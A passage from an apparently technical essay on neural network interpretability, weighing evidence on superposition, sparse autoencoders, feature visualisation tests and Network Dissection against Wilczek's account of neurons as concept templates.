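Five units can form exactly ten pairs, so in the last row each feature can have a different pair. These are the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting, and a typical network may show a less regular pattern. Still, whether the units in this small design fit Wilczek's description depends on the data, which suggests that his claim could be true of only some layers.

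Networks can also calculate with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values. If each unit did only one job, this would take two units per feature, to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the same construction as the contrast unit u. The networks computed the absolute values of more features than this would allow, with some error. Theorists have since shown how to build a one-layer network that checks whether both features are on in every pair among m features, using only about m^(2/3) units, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so almost none of the pairs could have its own unit.

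This shows that superposition is possible and sometimes optimal. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

### Other ways to get a mixed unit

Superposition implies polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without it. A layer with enough units for all its features may still store them along directions that don't line up with individual units. Suppose two units store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both features affect both units, yet the directions are perpendicular, and rotating them by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. In superposition there are more features than units, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

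Training can also leave units mixed by accident. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on this incidental polysemanticity and point out that units with random weights are likely to be polysemantic too. In other cases a network may mix two features because later layers treat them alike, or it may use a dense code, somewhat like binary numbers, that has no separate directions for intelligible features.

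Finally, a unit may look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. A unit that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond when the gas got hotter and also when it mixed with another gas. Someone who knew no thermodynamics could easily conclude that the unit had two unrelated templates.

The next step depends on which explanation is right. If the features are merely rotated, a researcher only has to find the right rotation, but if the layer is in superposition, they have to look for more directions than there are units.

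### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, usually with one hidden layer, that learns to reproduce the activity of a layer in the network under study. Its own hidden layer is much larger than the layer it reproduces, and researchers call its hidden units latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the standard form. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder computes

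fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ)

where h is the layer's activity, c is a learned constant, and fᵢ is the activation of latent i. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each latent has a decoder direction dᵢ, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. A common choice of training loss is

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using a lot of latent activity. A larger λ gives sparser explanations but usually less accurate ones. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent activations for each input.

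For the pentagon, an ideal autoencoder would have five latents, one for each arrow. Suppose it keeps only the largest activation. If feature 1 is on by itself, latent 1 reproduces h exactly. But if features 1 and 3 are on together, h points along feature 2, so latent 2 reproduces h exactly even though feature 2 is off. The penalty version makes the same mistake, because one activation of 0.62 incurs a smaller penalty than two activations of 1. Both versions assume that the sparsest explanation is the true one, which is often reasonable but isn't proved by a perfect reconstruction.

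In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward units. They obtained thousands of latents, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A year later, Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also dates the use of autoencoders on billion-parameter models to mid-2024.

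Vision research has produced similar results, including the curve features that researchers had missed in InceptionV1. In 2025 Mateusz Pach and colleagues reported that latents trained on CLIP's image features were more consistent in what they responded to than the original units.

These results make a good case that many intelligible features exist as directions and that single units often obscure them. But much of the evidence consists of the examples that activate a latent most strongly, which is also the main kind of evidence that single units represent features.

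### Intelligible latents in an untrained network

If intelligible latents reflect what a network has learned, they should be rare in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Some of these copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

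They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote an explanation of each latent from its examples, then judged whether tokens highlighted in other passages activated it. In many settings, especially the larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. Scores for the control were near chance.

However, latents in the later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. A plausible explanation for the latents in random models is that language is already sparse. The word "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network still produces different activations for it than for other words, so an autoencoder can find a latent for it. Heap and colleagues offer this only as speculation, along with the possibility that random networks create sparse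 structure themselves.

This result undermines the scores more than it does autoencoders, because a latent can be perfectly intelligible even if training contributed nothing to it. Wilczek's account has the same difficulty with untrained units.

### Latents that matter most and mean least

Averages can also mislead because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, most of which hardly ever activate. A score that counts them all equally will mostly reflect the rare ones. Zhang and Wang instead measured a latent's dominance, its average share of the total latent activation for an input. Across hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on each input, and in some autoencoders for more than 30 per cent.

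The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the others. They were also more redundant, with several having nearly the same decoder direction. Making an autoencoder sparser tended to increase dominance, and did so in GPT-2 for 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Zhang and Wang ask whether greater sparsity splits activity into finer features or mainly concentrates it in a few latents.

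They also describe how a polysemantic latent can go undetected. Suppose a latent responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has about a 1 per cent chance of containing either, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates would usually predict correctly that the latent does not activate anywhere in the sample.

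So autoencoders have not eliminated polysemanticity. At worst, they have moved some of it from the network's units to a few heavily used latents, where an average over all latents hides it.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features need more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days is a rotation. A list of seven directions would identify each day but leave out their order, which the arithmetic requires. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 are similar, since the orientation of a curve is also circular.

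Features can also lie along a curve. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions. A family of autoencoder latents covers this curve, each responding to one stretch of it. A defender of the directions view can say that these latents are the real features, and Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This defence seems to me too convenient if nothing could then count against the view.

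A direction's meaning may also depend on how strong the activity along it is. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activity can switch units in later layers on or off. As the mathematics of A[x] implies, the later layers may then apply different templates to the weak and strong versions, so doubling the activity along a dog direction does not necessarily make the dog feature twice as strong.

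These examples are compatible with the weak claim that networks represent many features as directions, which a lot of evidence now supports. Critics within the field distinguish this claim from the strong feature hypothesis that every variable in a network's computation is a direction with a simple meaning. If that were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

The strong hypothesis is much less plausible. An ordinary computer program may count how many times it has repeated a step, and this count corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A network could have such variables too. *Relational Composition* (2024) gives the example of "ID" vectors, which work like labels that bind the properties of one object in a text. They matter to the computation, but someone who looked for their meaning in the text would probably find none.

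A long list of features can also miss the structure that makes the network work. For example, a network might store coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and so reconstruct each coloured shape with one active latent rather than separate ones for colour and shape. The latents would be easy to interpret, but they would hide the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one latent for every example in the data.

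Some knowledge may not be stored as a feature. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may prefer one move to another because of the search as a whole, without any internal variable that stands for the reason. It is unclear how much of what language models do works this way, but the strong hypothesis is true only if very little of it does.

### Why the unit axes may still be special

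An obvious objection is that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from all other directions. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives 1 and −1 again. Because the order of the steps affects the result, rotating the layer can change how the network behaves. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and agree that it makes features more likely to line up with units. In their toy networks, features lined up with units when they occurred often enough.

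Many autoencoders, including those of Heap and colleagues, work on the residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token, to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on these numbers individually, so there is little reason to expect each one to have a meaning. Finding better directions in the residual stream therefore doesn't show that individual feed-forward units lack meaning, since such a function does act on each of them.

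Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, made a more direct case for feed-forward units in 2025. They reported that the circuits behind a language model's answers were about as sparse when described in units as in autoencoder latents. On a test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of roughly 100 units was enough to control the model's behaviour. When a question required the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of units handled particular steps. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* also found that feed-forward units compare well with latents.

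A circuit can be sparse even if some of its units respond to several unrelated things. For example, a unit could be indispensable for verb agreement and also respond to recipes. But its other meanings may not matter if the aim is to explain one answer. Units also have the advantage that they can be found without training a second network.

Overlapping directions also make it harder to map the connections between features. Suppose a later unit reads feature 1 in the pentagon, using the weights (1, 0). It then has an effective weight of 0.31 on features 2 and 5, and of −0.81 on features 3 and 4, only because their arrows are not at right angles to the first. A diagram of connections between features would include all these, although the network may have no use for them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue for getting from explanations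 of single examples to an account of a whole network.

### Whether a direction is itself a template

Reading a direction means taking a weighted sum, which is what a unit does with its inputs. Part of Elhage and colleagues' argument for linear features is that a unit set up to match a "weight template" will fire more strongly as the match improves. A latent in a sparse autoencoder also has a list of weights, a bias and a ReLU, so it literally fits Wilczek's sentence about hidden neurons, except that it belongs to a network the researcher added.

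In their account of the superposition hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. Wilczek's picture would then be correct for the larger, imaginary network but wrong for the real one. Elhage and colleagues' preferred working definition of a feature, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit.

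The problems with Wilczek's account also apply to directions. A direction with a threshold picks out a half-space rather than a neighbourhood, so a large input that matches the direction poorly can score higher than a small input that matches it well. The weights that detect a feature may also differ from the direction that represents it. An autoencoder keeps the detecting weights wᵢ and the direction dᵢ as separate lists, because a good detector has to discount other features whose directions overlap. Only wᵢ is a template in Wilczek's sense.

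His claim that a neuron creates a concept by firing is harder to apply to directions. A network has a fixed number of units, each of which adds a variable that later layers can use, but a layer has infinitely many directions, so there must be some way to pick out the few that represent concepts. An autoencoder picks them by assuming sparsity, which is an assumption about the network rather than something the network does. For a direction to be one of the network's own concepts, later layers would have to respond to activity along it, and finding intelligible latents does not establish that they do.

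## Whether an optimised image shows what a unit detects

An optimised image is one input that a unit responds to very strongly. Researchers usually take it to show what the unit detects in ordinary pictures. If it does, a person who has seen the image should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. A group at the University of Tübingen tested this in 2020 and found that optimised images helped people make these predictions, but ordinary photographs helped more.

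### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a certain channel of InceptionV1. The other activated it very weakly, and guessing would be right half the time. Participants usually also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were either optimised images, made by the method of the 2017 *Feature Visualization* article, or photographs.

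In the first experiment, ten people did little better than chance without reference images. They chose correctly 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more. People also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. When participants saw one strongly activating image instead of eighteen references, they scored about 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

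Borowski and colleagues found little evidence for critics' long-standing suspicion that published visualisations come from unusually clear units. Participants did slightly better on units that the 2017 article had picked out as interpretable than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Opinions of the optimised images varied a great deal, and a few participants found them exhausting to look at. The researchers admit that they were often surprised when someone got a difficult unit right, and that they could not tell how the person had done it.

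The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the two pictures people had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the point of explaining a unit is to explain how it behaves on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means that the task can't separate what a unit detects from whatever usually accompanies it. For example, many of the top photographs for the curve detector 3b:379 were of clocks. A participant who wrongly concluded that the unit detects clocks would pick the photograph of a clock and score a point. Someone who had seen only an optimised image of curves would have a more accurate idea of the unit but might take longer to spot the curve in the photograph.

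Supporters of optimised images had claimed that the images isolate the causes of a unit's response, so a fairer test is whether they help people predict what happens when part of a picture changes. Several of the same researchers ran this test in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asking people to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit. They found no evidence that optimised images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did.

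### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and its units might be harder to understand than those of later networks. Under the superposition hypothesis, features may share units less in a larger network, because it has more of them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine image networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training data ranged from about one million pictures to 400 million. The researchers drew units at random from each network, 767 in all, and recruited more than 1,900 people online to do the two-choice task. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

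Scale made no useful difference. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every network, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Optimised images were again less helpful than photographs for every network on which the researchers tried them. They made none for the two vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method. People did significantly better with optimised images from a version of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, that had been trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from the ordinary version. This fits the suspicion that ordinary visualisations contain some of the same fine patterns that fool networks. Photographs were still far more helpful than optimised images for the robust network.

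This result counts against the hope that better performance would also make individual units easier to interpret. It does not necessarily count against superposition, because a larger network can also learn more features and so may have just as many per unit as a small one.

All these scores were raised by an easy feature of the task: the two photographs came from opposite ends of a unit's activation range across the whole ImageNet collection. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, using ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained in the style of CLIP. They drew the photographs first from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then from around the 95th and 85th. The reference images stayed the same.

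A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of pictures. Yet this small change reduced accuracy with optimised images almost to chance. The researchers did not test optimised images beyond this step. Accuracy with reference photographs also fell sharply at the first step, and kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

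A unit may respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, so reference images from the top may not show what causes its weaker activations. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes a sudden change in what the unit responds to less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one. For example, many of the weaker activations of 3b:379 came from pictures with no obvious curve.

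The harder version of the task matters more for Wilczek's account. He says that a unit fires when the match is close enough, so knowing when it fires requires knowing how much deviation it tolerates as well as what the ideal input looks like. Unit 3b:379 fires for many more image patches than the top 1 per cent. At best, an optimised image shows people the ideal input, and these results suggest that it shows them very little about how far an input can differ from that ideal and still make the unit fire.

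The team estimated that testing every unit in InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for an automatic substitute. They had already tried two simple candidates without success, finding that units were no easier for people to understand if they fired rarely or if their activity was concentrated in one part of the picture. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) followed up with an automated measure, which can cover many more units than a panel of volunteers can. But a measure that succeeds by matching people's answers in the two-choice task will also match the answers of a participant who mistakes a curve detector for a clock detector.

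### Following the image through the network

Researchers can also compare the activity that optimised images and photographs produce inside the network, which the human tests do not examine. If an optimised "cat" image shows what makes a network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units across the layers as photographs of cats do.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this idea into what they call a sanity check. They applied it to the output units of InceptionV1, whose function is known because training requires each one to respond to a particular class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each. At every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for different pairs of inputs. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which is high if the activations that are largest for one input also tend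 to be largest for the other.

They rescaled the result so that 1 stands for the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 for the usual similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, and a cat and an aeroplane have 0.20. If an optimised cat image has a correlation of 0.21 with cat photographs, its score is

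(0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1

In the first two-thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0, meaning that photographs of a class resembled the optimised image for that class no more than they resembled photographs of other classes. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Some of this might be harmless, since a pencil drawing of a cat can be good even though its edges and textures differ from those in a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that processing may differ in the earliest layers. But they argue that the network should process both kinds of image similarly in the layers that the 2017 article described as responding to object parts and more complex concepts, since the optimised image is supposed to show those features.

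They also considered whether any unfamiliar image would fail, using photographs from two other collections, one with the same classes as ImageNet and one, NINCO, with none of them. Photographs of the same class from either collection resembled each other much more than the optimised images resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity does not cause the failure, or the optimised images are far more unfamiliar than photographs of classes the network was not trained on.

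They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That seems right for the output units of this network, but it is less clear how much follows for hidden units, which are the ones that matter for Wilczek's claim. An image optimised for an output unit can activate it through unusual processing in any layer of the network, whereas a curve detector in an early layer has only a few layers beneath it. The check may also slightly underestimate how similar natural images are to optimised images that repeat a motif all over the canvas, because it compares activations position by position (the largest layer has 802,816 activations). Comparing photographs of the same class allows for a cat on the left or the right, but probably not for a dozen cats' faces at once.

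### What the extremes leave undetermined

Better optimisation might produce pictures that pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues separately argue, on mathematical grounds, that even a perfect maximum would not be enough to show what a unit detects.

Suppose a researcher knows which input activates a unit most, which activates it least, and both activations, where every number in an input lies between 0 and 1. To predict the unit's activation for any other input, the researcher can guess the midpoint between the two known activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for the units of neural networks in general, no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

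The idea of the proof is clear from two units with a single input x:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. But f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs, while g has already reached 1 by x = 0.5. The researcher has the same information about both units and so must make the same prediction for both at x = 0.5, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't even tell whether the activation there is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. (Both units have flat stretches, so their extremes are not unique, but tilting those stretches very slightly would fix this and leave the argument intact.) Knowing that the unit belongs to a small ReLU network, or that its activation never falls as x rises, doesn't help, because both facts are true of both units.

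One might blame the bend in the ReLU. But the problem remains for a unit that computes nothing more than a weighted sum. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, and compare

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Each sum is lowest, at 0, when both pixels are black and highest, at 1, when both are white, so the optimised image for each unit is an all-white strip. If only the first pixel is white, the first sum is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. The two units depend almost entirely on different pixels, even though the same inputs produce their extremes. So even the template of a linear unit, the simplest kind, cannot be recovered from the inputs that activate it most and least.

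(The published proof for linear units uses a different pair, with extremes at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), and treats a minimum at (0, 0) as a case where the unit can be worked out exactly. The two sums above are a counterexample. On this point the problem is worse than the paper claims.)

The four-pixel edge detector has the same ambiguity. Its best picture, two black pixels followed by two white ones, accurately shows its template only because the four weights are equal in size. A unit with the weights −0.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 0.1 has the same best picture and the same highest weighted sum, although the two outer pixels barely affect the sum.

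The limit on brightness causes this ambiguity, because optimisation pushes every helpful pixel all the way to white, whether it helps a lot or a little. Geirhos and colleagues point out that some constraints remove the ambiguity for linear units. If the input must have a length of 1, for instance, the best input for the first sum is about (0.99, 0.11) and the best for the second is (0.11, 0.99), each exactly in proportion to the weights. Limiting the picture's total strength can therefore make it a better copy of the template, as well as tidier. The better copy is only certain for linear units. A deeper unit's input template changes from one picture to the next, so even a perfect copy of the template at the maximum would show only one of many.

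### How much to ask of a picture

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that for any unit, another possible unit has the same extremes but behaves very differently. It doesn't show that training would ever produce that second unit. In the first Tübingen experiment, people scored 82 per cent with optimised images, which would be hard to explain if the extremes of trained units were unrelated to the rest of their behaviour.

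Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. They think the way people read these pictures happens to suit many of the units in that network, and that a person who does better than chance on those units would do worse than chance on other units that produce the same pictures. Researchers currently can't tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The counterexamples are also very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn. How often it does learn them is an open problem, and solving it would take a much better theory of what training produces than anyone has.

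This defence is sound, but the same reasoning also counts against natural examples and Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. As Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge of natural examples, two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still differ on all the others. No finite set of measurements determines a function without assumptions about it, so scientists in every field make such assumptions and then test what follows from them. In the research on curve detectors, those tests included showing the units drawn curves and examining their incoming weights. Most of the support for the conclusion that the units detect curves comes from these later tests, and it would remain even if the optimised images had suggested the right answer only by luck.

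Geirhos and colleagues similarly endorse optimised images for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and they advise researchers to use other methods alongside. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never be enough by itself. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. It is sharpest when nobody goes on to test the hypotheses. A person with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these images.

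The theorem also suggests that people should find a unit easier to understand from an optimised image if the unit is closer to linear, because a single picture can represent a linear unit under the right constraint. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with 84 InceptionV1 units for which Zimmermann's team had human scores. They started from photographs that already excited each unit, ran the usual optimisation, and measured the angle between successive gradients. Because the gradient is the unit's input template for the current picture, a small angle means that the template barely changes from step to step. Units with smaller angles at the start of the optimisation tended to have better human scores (the rank correlation was −0.36). The relation faded over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, based on how far the optimisation path departs from a straight line, showed no relation. The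 researchers rightly call this preliminary, but it is what one would expect if people understand a unit to the extent that one template describes it.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) responds to these problems by generating an image whose effects inside the network are statistically similar to those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. For an output unit, it uses 50 photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, it uses the 50 small patches of training images that activate the unit most, each from a different image.

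The method compares each channel's activations, in several layers, with those for a set of reference photographs. Suppose a channel has only three positions, and its activations for the image under construction are 5, 0 and 2. In the reference photographs, the channel's activations, sorted from smallest to largest, average 0, 1 and 3. The largest activation should then be 3, the middle one 1 and the smallest 0, so the targets for the three positions are 3, 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations and these targets, and the optimiser changes the image to reduce it.

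Sorting by size allows a feature to appear anywhere in the image. But eyes can no longer fill the image, because too many positions would then have a high activation in the channels that respond to eyes. Exciting a channel far more than photographs do does not improve the objective either.

Görgün and colleagues compared their images with those from three earlier methods. The first, Fourier, is essentially the method of the 2017 article. MACO, from 2023, lets the optimiser shift the waves that make up the picture but keeps their strengths typical of a photograph. DeepInversion, from 2020, also uses statistics of the network's activations, but it only makes images for output classes. The researchers tested whether ResNet-50 itself and a separate model, CLIP, assigned each image to its intended class.

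| Images | ResNet-50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

In the first row, each image was optimised to excite one output unit, but the network assigned nearly four out of five images to another class. VITAL also worked on vision transformers, which Zimmermann's team had left out because there was no accepted method for them. For one of these transformers, CLIP recognised 68 per cent of VITAL's images, compared with 4 per cent of MACO's.

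In a study with 58 participants, people also gave VITAL's images better ratings than those of the other methods, and their own descriptions of VITAL's images came closer to the true class. A second study, with 42 participants, followed the protocol of the 2021 experiment on causal understanding. For nine hidden units of ResNet-50, people answered correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL's images, 89 per cent with MACO's and 87 per cent with Fourier's. Photographs had beaten optimised images in the two-choice tests of 2020 and 2023. Görgün and colleagues report no condition with photographs instead of generated images, so it is unclear whether VITAL has closed that gap.

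Another result suggests that the older methods may not have been working at their best in this study. For 90 hidden units, the researchers compared the activation produced by a generated image with the activations produced by the unit's 50 best photographs. A Fourier image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only about 31 per cent of the time, and a MACO image about 26 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for VITAL. The Fourier and MACO rates are surprisingly low for methods designed to maximise activation. Geirhos and colleagues had found that optimised images usually activate units far more than photographs do, and one of their networks was also a ResNet-50. However, the two groups used different settings and may have measured activation differently.

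Görgün and colleagues neither run the sanity check on VITAL nor discuss it. They do show that, in the last hidden layer, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fall in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, whereas the Fourier images all fall in one spot far from any photograph. But that layer is in the last third of the network, where the images in the original check had also begun to resemble photographs after failing to do so in earlier layers. VITAL would probably do better in those earlier layers, because it adjusts its images to match photographs in early layers as well as late ones. A good score would then result partly from the method's own objective.

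Geirhos and colleagues themselves describe how an image can pass the check and still mislead. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass through the network just as the photographs do, and viewers would conclude that the unit detects cows. This is a particular danger for a method that copies the statistics of photographs, since those statistics include everything the photographs have in common. The images do depend on the reference photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, the share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 67 to 47 per cent, although ResNet-50 still classified nearly all of them correctly.

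To fix this for hidden units, they weight each activation by its relevance. They work backwards from the chosen unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to its response. For a unit that detects an animal's ear, activity caused by the grass behind the animal should then count for little. This addresses the right problem, but the picture is only as trustworthy as the relevance scores.

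Görgün and colleagues also tried the weighting on some output classes, including agaric, a kind of mushroom. The unweighted image showed more of the mushroom, including the stem, while the weighted one showed little but the cap and the colour of the spores, which seem to be what the network relies on. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the network.

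## Whether a unit fires only when its concept is present

In his essay for Edge, Wilczek writes that a unit fires "precisely when" the concept in its template is present. A unit with a template for dogs would then fire whenever there is a dog and at no other time. Lists of the images that excite a unit most can't test either half of this claim, because they leave out its responses to nearly all other images.

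Researchers test the two claims with two measures. Precision is how often the concept is present when the unit fires. Recall is how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Both depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts as firing. Suppose we show an invented unit 100,000 photographs, 10,000 of them with dogs:

| What counts as firing | Dog photographs | Other photographs | Precision | Recall |
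|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above 0 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 25% | 90% |
| Above 2 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 60% |
| Above 8 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1% |

The last row covers the 100 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, and all of them show dogs. The unit also fires weakly for 27,000 photographs without dogs, so someone who looked only at the top 100 would wrongly call it a perfect dog detector. The unit would fire "precisely when" a dog is present only if both columns showed 100 per cent at the same threshold.

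Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If half the photographs showed dogs and the unit behaved as before, the precision in the first row would rise from 25 to 75 per cent.

### Network Dissection

Measuring precision and recall for many concepts requires pictures in which someone has marked where each concept appears. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several existing datasets into one such collection, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, and most of the labels apply to individual pixels. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

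Their method tests one channel of a convolutional layer at a time:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the areas above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked areas with the labelled areas for every concept, and give the unit the label that overlaps best, provided that the overlap exceeds 0.04.

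The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), added up over the images:

IoU = area both marked and labelled / area marked or labelled or both

An IoU of 1 means that the two areas coincide exactly. The threshold of 0.04 is very low, as a little algebra shows. If precision and recall refer to areas of the picture, then

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

A unit whose precision and recall are both 1/13 has an IoU of 0.04, because 1/(1/precision + 1/recall − 1) = 1/(13 + 13 − 1) = 1/25. A unit that scores slightly higher gets the label "dog", even if over 90 per cent of the area it marks contains no dog and it misses over 90 per cent of the area that does.

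Some leniency is reasonable because activation maps are coarse, so even a good detector will spill over the edges of objects. The threshold is also well above chance: if a concept covers 0.5 per cent of the total area and a unit marks areas at random, the expected IoU is only about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks compare with one another. Some units also score well above the threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, mentions detectors for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25. But if precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.25 means that each is only 40 per cent.

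The researchers checked Network Dissection's labels against people's judgements, using a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that was trained to recognise scenes. Some people had described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and others had checked whether the descriptions fitted. If a description fitted, the unit counted as interpretable. Another group judged whether the Network Dissection label also fitted.

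| Layer | Units that people could interpret | Share of these with a fitting automatic label | Colour units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 36 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 45 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 44 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 19 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 12 | 114 |

The last two columns divide the interpretable units by type, leaving out textures, materials, parts and scenes. They support Wilczek's claim that later layers detect objects. About 54 per cent of all layer 5 units were interpretable and had a fitting automatic label, compared with about 22 per cent in layer 1. Some of the failures occurred because a unit can't get the right label if what it detects is missing from Broden's vocabulary. But the judges saw only the 15 patches that excited each unit most, so their approval shows little about what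 else made it fire.

### What happens when the axes rotate

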